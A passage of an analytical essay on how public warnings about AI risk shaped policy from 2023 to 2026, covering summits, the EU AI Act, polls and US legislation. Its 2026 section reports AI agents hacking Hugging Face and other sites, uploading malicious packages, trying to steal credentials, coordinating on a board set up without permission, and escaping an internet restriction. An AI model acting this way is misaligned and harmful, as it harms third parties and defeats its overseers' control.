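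The executive order's contents are better evidence that the warnings mattered. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make developers tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and hand over the results of their safety tests. Probably no model on the market had used that much computing, so the rule was aimed at future models of unusual power, which is close to what the signatories had been worrying about. Nothing similar appeared in the *Blueprint*. But developers did not have to pass any tests, and the order did nothing to bring about the slowdown in training that the pause letter had asked for.

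### Bletchley Park

Britain changed direction more visibly. On 29 March 2023, a week after the pause letter, the government published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators and proposed no new law for the time being. The paper had taken months to prepare, so it reflects what ministers thought before the warnings. On 24 April they announced £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models, which they presented largely as a way to build British capability. On 24 May Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the statement issued afterwards mentioned "existential threats". On 7 June, eight days after the extinction statement, Sunak announced an international summit on AI safety.

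The summit passes the timing test, but Sunak had heard the warning privately from three of its most prominent signatories six days before they made it public. News coverage may have persuaded him that a summit would be popular, or that other leaders would come. He also had reasons of his own, since he wanted post-Brexit Britain to become a centre for AI companies and AI safety rules. In a speech a week before the summit, he quoted the extinction statement, then said that Britain would not rush to regulate.

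The taskforce shows a more direct link between a published warning and a decision. In April the *Financial Times* published an essay about the race to "God-like AI" by Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI companies. In June the government made him chairman of the taskforce. By November the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute, whose job was to test advanced models for dangerous abilities. The government had committed the money before Hinton's departure and the extinction statement, but the money's purpose changed afterwards.

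At Bletchley Park, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration acknowledging that AI could do catastrophic harm. Several companies agreed to let governments test their new models. Neither agreement was binding, and Britain gave up little. In that respect the summit resembled disaster relief more than military intervention. Livingston argues that media pressure has more influence over operations that are inexpensive and safe, and this seems to hold outside foreign wars too. Of the decisions made in 2023, the summit is the one most likely not to have happened without the warnings, though the private meetings may have mattered more than the headlines.

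### The European Union

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read out the extinction statement in her annual address to the European Parliament in September 2023. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price writes that the question of extinction risk from AI had been on "some surprising tables lately", including those of the White House and 10 Downing Street.

The European Commission had proposed the European Union's AI Act more than two years earlier, in April 2021, as a law about uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. The proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, which people can use for almost anything. The member states added such models to their version of the text, which they agreed on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release. They must have drafted most of that version before ChatGPT came out.

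Politicians said at the time that the pause letter did influence the next stage. On 17 April 2023 twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the law published a reply. They found some of the letter alarmist but shared its concern about the speed of progress, promised rules written specifically for these models, and called for a world summit. Parliament voted for such rules on 14 June. The reply is more convincing than most testimony about media influence, because the members wrote it before the vote and made a promise they could later be criticised for breaking.

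In November France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the rules with codes of conduct, partly to protect their own AI companies. They won some concessions but failed to replace the rules. The agreement of 8 December required all providers of general-purpose models to document them, and added safety duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Companies that break the rules can be fined up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

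Of the decisions that followed the 2023 warnings, the EU's AI Act imposed the most requirements on developers, and it had also been in preparation the longest before the headlines. The European Parliament already had a bill, a committee and a timetable, so members could respond to public alarm by changing a few articles. The US Congress had no comparable bill close to passing. It held hearings and private forums in 2023 but passed no law on the safety of advanced models that year or the next.

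### What the public thought

Many Americans were worried about AI before the extinction statement. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll published on 17 May 2023, 61 per cent said that AI could threaten the future of civilisation. That July, YouGov polled 1,001 American voters for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours stricter AI rules. According to Vox, 72 per cent wanted to slow AI development and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up. Eighty-two per cent did not trust the companies to regulate themselves, and 65 per cent wanted developers to show that advanced models were safe before releasing them.

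No government did what those answers implied. As with the polls on genocide in 1994, people agreed with a proposal when asked, but few pressed politicians to carry it out. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that warnings of extinction are a poor way to build a movement, and finds little strong evidence that the 2023 statement and the coverage of it raised public interest.

The Pew Research Center found that 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in the summer of 2023, up from 38 per cent in December 2022. The warnings, ChatGPT or both could have caused the rise, and only an experiment can separate their effects.

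### Experiments with headlines

Critics of the extinction statement feared that people who worried about rogue machines in the future might stop caring about biased software, deepfakes and lost jobs in the present. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments in the first half of 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group, which read none.

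Headlines about existential risk raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. The second experiment gave the critics some support, because participants who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But this drop narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple tests, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment. All groups in that experiment thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

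These experiments show how a few headlines affect someone's opinions a few minutes later. Officials and foundations might still neglect present harms even if the public does not, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists funding and regulatory attention among the questions the experiments leave open. The events of 2023 do not suggest much neglect. Biden's order dealt at length with discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs. On the first day of the Bletchley summit, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work largely on AI's present harms. The summit itself is the best evidence for the critics, since three of its four round tables on risk were about extreme dangers and one was about democracy, rights and fairness.

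A longer message may persuade people more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a Harvard event in March 2026 about a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Among the 89 people who answered surveys before and after the event, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to human extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimate and none lowered it, while no self-described expert raised theirs. But the respondents had chosen to attend and were already far more worried than the general public. The study also had no control group or one-month follow-up.

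### What lasted

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the reporting duty for large models. Republicans had promised this in their platform the previous summer, arguing that the order held back innovation. An executive order is the quickest way to respond to public alarm, but a later president can cancel it with a signature.

In California, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down and hire outside auditors, and they could have been sued for catastrophic harm. One of the bill's sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. The legislature passed the bill in August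 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He argued that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and he noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in his state. Newsom also appointed a group of experts, whose work led to a milder law, SB 53, which he signed a year later. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

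The summits continued, but their subject gradually changed. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety policies for their most advanced models. The next meeting, in Paris in February 2025, was called the AI Action Summit. Vice President J. D. Vance told attendees that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety, and the United States and Britain did not sign the summit's declaration. The fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, was called the AI Impact Summit.

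This looks a good deal like the "issue-attention cycle" that the economist Anthony Downs described half a century earlier. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that American interest in a domestic problem usually passes through five stages:

1. Experts are alarmed but the public has not noticed.
2. Some dramatic event alarms the public, which is confident that somebody can solve the problem quickly.
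3. People realise what a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged, frightened or bored, and another problem takes over.
5. The problem stays in the background, but programmes created at the height of interest usually survive and do some good.

The first three stages fit 2023 and 2024 fairly well. Researchers had worried about AI for years before ChatGPT alarmed the wider public, politicians responded with a summit and a set of promises, and the fight over SB 1047 showed that serious rules would affect a profitable industry. The fourth stage fits less well. GDELT Project's *OpenAI & ChatGPT Are Fading In The News* found that mentions of the company and its chatbot had declined on television and online, but business channels and websites were shifting to generative AI as a whole, and the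 JRC count peaked again in early 2024. The share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI was 51 per cent in 2024 and 50 per cent in 2025, almost the same as in 2023. Biden's order ended because his opponents won an election after promising to repeal it, not because the public lost interest.

Downs also thought the problems most likely to go through the cycle were those that hurt only a minority, usually less than 15 per cent of the population. Extinction would affect everyone, but nobody is suffering from it yet, so it may be even harder to keep in people's minds.

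His fifth stage is the most useful for judging 2023, because several of the bodies created that year survived. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and kept testing models. The American one, announced at the time of Bletchley, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The scientific report on AI risks that governments commissioned at Bletchley from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio still appears. Like Britain's programme for Syrian refugees, these bodies had staff and a task, so they could continue without new headlines every month. The European rules lasted too, partly for a similar reason and partly because undoing a law takes far longer than revoking an order.

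## AI warnings in 2026: incidents, public alarm and what was decided

The people who signed the 2023 letters were warning about things AI systems had not yet done. Something closer to what they feared happened between 11 and 13 July 2026, when AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing their hacking ability. In its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI says it found on 20 July that they were probably responsible.

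The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* lists what came out over the following weeks. Anthropic disclosed four hacks by its agents, and Meta one. OpenAI admitted that its agents had also hacked a German wiki and reached RubyGems, a store of code used across the software industry. Researchers said the agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages there and tried to steal credentials. OpenAI called the agents' actions "benign". In late August METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published an investigation of the first attack. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board they had set up without permission, and about 700 had joined the attack. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

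In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland calls events that can push a problem up the political agenda "focusing events". A focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, and it does harm or reveals that greater harm is possible. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at about the same time. Officials therefore have little chance to play the problem down before people hear of it, and groups that already wanted a new policy can use the event at once.

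The Hugging Face attack only partly fits this description. It was sudden and unusual, and people worried about it mainly because of what more capable agents might do later. But the public learned about it in stages. OpenAI knew its agents were involved before most people did, and the number of agents came out about six weeks after the attack. Unlike with a forecast, reporters had an actual event to cover, but there was hardly anything to film.

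### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In July more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Politicians took much less notice of it than of a single researcher who resigned in September.

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September and wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". Two days later the post had more than 150 million views (Forlini, 2026). *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the post with two earlier ones about resignations. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million in 48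 hours.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that the warning became far more explosive when Evan Hubinger backed it. Hubinger leads an Anthropic research team that works on keeping AI systems under human control. He put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent, and said that Anthropic had no plan for controlling superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Hindustan Times' *America’s great AI freakout has begun*, reprinted from the *Wall Street Journal*, says that few experts in the industry believe AI will cause extinction. That doesn't contradict Hubinger, because someone who puts the chance of a disaster at 10 per cent doesn't expect it to happen.

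The same article describes how far the alarm spread. Wikipedia's page on existential risk from AI received more than ten times its usual traffic, a record for the page. Two parents at a school hockey game asked Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, what was going on. In *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, Bonilla (2026) called AI the "consensus top story" on the three networks' evening news on 14 September. Bonilla, who writes for a conservative media monitor, thought that ABC and NBC were echoing hysterical fears.

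Lichtenberg offers two explanations for Coxon's reach. One is that Americans had already turned against data centres, the large buildings of computers that run AI, because of electricity prices and other local worries. The other is what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views does not show whether Coxon was right, nor does it show how many people read him, because one person can view a post several times.

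Neither explanation accounts well for the weaker response to the July letter. Opinion on data centres had already turned by March, and the first reports that OpenAI's models had escaped a test came out before the letter. But by September METR had described the attack in detail, a senior colleague had supported Coxon, and CNN had interviewed him. He was also one identifiable person who had given up his job. Having an identifiable person give a warning may matter as much as having an identifiable victim of a war, such as Alan Kurdi.

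| Date in 2026 | Warnings and attention | Decisions and official responses |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July | | Illinois's governor signs a law on audits of advanced AI |
| Later in July | Hugging Face attack; employees' letter | |
| August | METR's report on the attack | OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training |
| Early September | | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announce a bill to pause advanced AI |
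| 8 to 11 September | Coxon resigns; record attention online | Senators discuss a bipartisan safety bill |
| 12 to 16 September | Heads of Anthropic and OpenAI call for a slowdown; AI leads the evening news | Trump calls the alarm a hoax |
| 20 to 30 September | OpenAI reports another incident | OpenAI pauses again; US–China dialogue; White House accord |
| October | | Trump's Super Intelligence Force starts work |
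| 3 November | Over half of voters in an exit poll say AI and data centres weighed heavily | Democrats win both houses of Congress |
| Rest of November | Scandal over chip sales to China | Tighter chip rules; new House caucus on AI safety |
| 3 December | | Companies set dates for carrying out the accord |

### Opinion before and after the alarm

The September poll results seem to be a result of the alarm. In a survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, 64 per cent said AI was developing "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow". The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* adds that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

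But Americans had given similar answers before the attack. In February, 63 per cent said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*. *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (Tech Newsday, 2026) reported that the share was 71 per cent in an Economist/YouGov poll in May. That month, nearly eight in ten registered voters told Fox News that it was extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Support for a pause also predated the attack. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a pause, just under two-thirds of adults backed an immediate one until developers had proved AI safe.

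Two polls published in September 2026 found different levels of support for a pause in AI development. Common Dreams reports that in a Politico poll published on 16 September, 48 per cent favoured pausing the development of more advanced models and 31 per cent favoured continuing. A week earlier, the polling firm Data for Progress had published a survey of more than 1,300 likely voters on the Sanders–Casar bill, which would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules, and ban superintelligence permanently. According to Common Dreams, 68 per cent supported the bill, including 63 per cent of Republicans, and 25 per cent opposed it.

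| Poll | Respondents | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February | US adults | Speed of AI's advance | 63% too quickly, 19% about right |
| AP-NORC, September | 2,140 US adults | Speed of AI's development | 64% too fast, 27% about right |
| Data for Progress, published 9 September | More than 1,300 likely voters | Temporary pause and permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
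| Politico, published 16 September | Americans | Pausing or continuing more advanced models | 48% pause, 31% continue |

The wording of the questions probably explains much of the gap. Data for Progress described a temporary pause with a condition for ending it, and linked it to a ban on something frightening. Politico asked respondents to choose between a pause and continued development, and about a fifth chose neither. The Data for Progress results also came out the day after Coxon resigned, so most respondents had probably answered before they heard of him.

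All this suggests that the alarm did much more to make people notice AI than to change what they wanted done about it. Gottheimer's neighbours may have thought for months that AI was moving too fast, but now they were telling a congressman. That is a political change that an ordinary opinion poll can easily miss.

### Decisions already under way

The timing suggests that the alarm did not produce several of the year's toughest-looking measures. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), dates Illinois's audit law to 6 July, five days before the attack began. The FRONTIER Act, the most comprehensive of the bipartisan bills in Congress, dates from June. California's new AI laws came in September, but legislators there normally have to introduce bills by February. The alarm could have changed the wording of the California laws or made the governor readier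 to sign them, but it is unlikely to have produced them.

The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of AI companies began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, Axios reported. It also looked like a response to bad publicity because the public found out about it in September, after weeks of such coverage. An official confirmed the investigation to Reuters on 30 September.

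The companies' own pauses are harder to classify. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. At the end of the month Anthropic said it had paused some riskier training for several weeks. Both announcements came after the hacks but before Coxon's post. The companies knew more about the hacks than any newspaper did, so the incidents themselves explain the pauses better than the coverage does.

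OpenAI announced a wider pause in late September, when attention was near its peak. In its report, the company attributed the pause to a new incident on 20 September, in which an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access. Bad publicity may have made it harder for OpenAI to carry on as usual, but losing control of an agent again was reason enough to stop. These pauses came closer than any government decision to what the July letter called for, but the companies could end them at any time.

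### Decisions that followed the alarm

There is better evidence that the alarm affected senators. On 10 September, LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* relayed a report from people with knowledge of talks between the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, the Senate majority leader. They said Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the safety bill the senators were working on. Few participants in the earlier cases gave such a direct account so soon.

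Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes aides who said the bill built on one that Klobuchar and Thune had already advanced through a committee in the previous Congress. The resignation therefore probably moved an old project up the agenda, as the agenda-setting effect would predict. Five days later, Thune was unsure whether the bill would get "any traction", and senators said their party had hardly discussed AI regulation at its policy lunch.

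The White House accord passes the timing test more clearly. On 15 September, a day after AI led the evening news, House Speaker Mike Johnson said he and Trump were summoning AI leaders to a meeting. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord. The companies promised internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the framework legal force later.

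The companies gave up little by signing. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had already called for outside evaluators and a slower pace on 12 September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had agreed with him. The accord included voluntary outside evaluation but not a slower pace. By early December, its signatories had only set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They would also "aim" for their boards' committees to meet by then.

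The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on 25 September, after Trump met President Xi Jinping. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, a Czech report from December, says the two leaders agreed that safety measures were needed. After a summer of AI incidents, governments could be expected to want such a channel. But the leaders were also negotiating over trade, and neither country committed to slower development in the talks. Without records of how the item reached the agenda, we can give media coverage at most part of the credit.

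### Why Trump rejected a slowdown

Trump's administration gave several reasons for refusing to slow AI down, the most substantial being competition with China. Johnson told reporters that with a moratorium "we will lose our edge to China", and Trump argued much the same. If American companies paused and Chinese ones did not, a rival government could end up with the most powerful systems, possibly with no one any safer.

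The argument is strongest against a pause by one country. It is weaker against a verified agreement with China, which is why the dialogue matters. It is weaker still against rules on testing or reporting, which need not cause much delay. Some Republicans supported such measures. Roll Call describes a bill by a Republican and a Democratic senator that would require the Energy Department to set up a programme to test advanced AI.

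Johnson also said that companies could regulate themselves and slow down if they wanted to. This overlooks the fear each company described, that its competitors would continue if it slowed down. The companies had asked for exemptions from competition law so that they could coordinate. The Los Angeles Times opinion column *Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn’t. Guess who’s winning* reports that Cruz opposed the exemptions. It also argues that they could make the companies less accountable if something went wrong.

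Trump said that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He may be right about the government's existing power, since hacking was already a crime. But prosecutors mostly act after the damage is done, and the warnings were about damage that might be irreversible.

The economy is another motive. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* says Trump sees the industry as an engine of the American stock market. Anthropic and OpenAI were also planning to sell shares to the public, and new rules might have lowered the value of those shares.

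Finally, the administration questioned the motives of the people giving the warnings. Trump called the alarm a "hoax" and compared it to warnings about climate change. David Sacks, an adviser on AI, alleged an "orchestrated media campaign", and Vice President Vance called the companies' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse". Established companies do sometimes want rules that burden smaller rivals. But Coxon told the *Wall Street Journal* that he had consulted others who had left AI companies, and that the decision to resign was his own. The claim of a hoax is also hard to reconcile with the hacks, because the companies themselves had admitted to them.

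Much of the conservative press repeated Trump's line. *Right-Wing Media Mock AI Concerns By Citing Climate 'Alarmism' And COVID 'Hysteria'*, from the liberal site The National Memo, quotes four Fox News hosts who compared the warnings to those about climate change or the pandemic. This fits the argument that the executive shapes the news. Reporters at other outlets had plenty of official critics to quote, including Republicans. Republican senator Thom Tillis rejected the word "hoax", and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon appeared at the same event as Sanders to argue for slowing down.

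### Was the policy settled?

The administration had high policy certainty on the pace of development, much as Clinton had over ground troops in Kosovo. The evidence, such as Trump's revocation of Biden's order and Vance's speech in Paris, predates the alarm by more than a year. The dissenting Republicans were outside the executive, so they do not count against certainty as Robinson defines it. As his model predicts, Trump, Vance and Sacks promoted their policy harder in mid-September instead of changing it.

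The administration was less certain about how to supervise the companies. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said the administration was already testing some models informally and that he wanted a firmer process. On 4 October Trump announced a task force to deal with AI (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes its first meeting on 15 October. The task force had until about mid-February to settle how the government should handle AI, which suggests that the government had not yet decided.

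The task force's leaders told companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", and planned a system for reporting hacks and other failures. Its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The meeting did not cover any new laws or rules. At a rally in Arizona that month, Trump said people needed to keep an eye on AI because it might become "too super", according to Kazpravda.kz's Russian-language report *Трамп высказался об использовании термина «сверхинтеллект»*.

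In about a month, Trump went from calling the alarm a hoax to creating a body to watch the industry. Public attention is a plausible cause, because the change came quickly and an election was approaching. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 per cent disapproved of his handling of AI. But the task force's interest in incident reports is closer to the hacks than to Coxon's warning about extinction, and officials might have wanted those reports even with little public attention.

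A more sceptical reading is that the accord and the task force were gestures of the kind officials described to Gowing over Bosnia, meant to make the government look active without changing policy. Trump's statement that the task force would keep America ahead in the technology supports this reading. In early December, a month after his party lost both houses of Congress, iDNES still described him as insisting that nobody should hold AI back. He had shifted somewhat on supervision but not on pace. If the companies miss their dates in December and January and face no consequences, the sceptical reading will look more plausible.

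### Congress, data centres and chips

Congress did no more than the president before the elections. On 16 September John Kennedy, a Republican senator, planned to seek unanimous consent for a bill requiring companies to keep a "kill switch" for their models. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that passing a broader AI bill before the elections would be "impossible". According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only measure with a plausible chance of passing was a fairly toothless one on the cost of electricity.

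The elections of 3 November gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote. Because the question combined the two subjects, the result does not distinguish voters angry about electricity bills from those afraid of extinction.

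The actions of voters and legislators suggest that electricity bills mattered a great deal. Voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, and on 9 November the Senate voted by 73 to 25 to advance a bill that includes protections against higher electricity costs. Local opposition had already blocked or delayed at least 75 data-centre projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026, before any of the summer's incidents. Restrictions like these are binding and could slow AI by limiting the computing power available to train it, but the campaign for them began over other grievances.

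Chip controls are a similar case. On 29 October the *New York Times* reported on links between the chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and a woman whom American intelligence believed to be working for China. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule against a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips abroad, and both parties' leaders in the House supported adding further limits to the annual defence bill. Officials had probably begun writing the rule before the scandal, since eighteen days is very little time to write one. Still, the attention helped a binding measure along because the measure served a goal the administration and Congress already shared, staying ahead of China. Acting on the warnings about losing control of AI would have put that goal at risk.

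Attention did increase the number of people in Washington working on AI safety. More than two dozen House members from both parties joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Scott Wiener, who had sponsored SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, won a seat in the House, as did William Lawrence, a Michigan Democrat who had campaigned against data centres and for a pause. House Democrats who lead committees asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*.

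WPXI reported in early December that there was no consensus on which ideas could become law or on whether federal rules should override state rules. Sanders wanted Congress to treat AI as a national emergency, and a new group, Irreplaceable, had begun a campaign of more than $1 million for an AI halt, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Most bills will need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats must win over at least four Republicans, and Trump can veto whatever passes. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the veto as protection against pauses and heavy regulation.

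The FRONTIER Act probably comes closest to a binding limit among the bills with Republican support. It would require audits and incident reports, and it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". In November its Democratic author, Lori Trahan, was adding rules on AI systems that help build their successors, but her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. Even if the bill became law, a member of Trump's cabinet would decide whether to use the power to suspend work.
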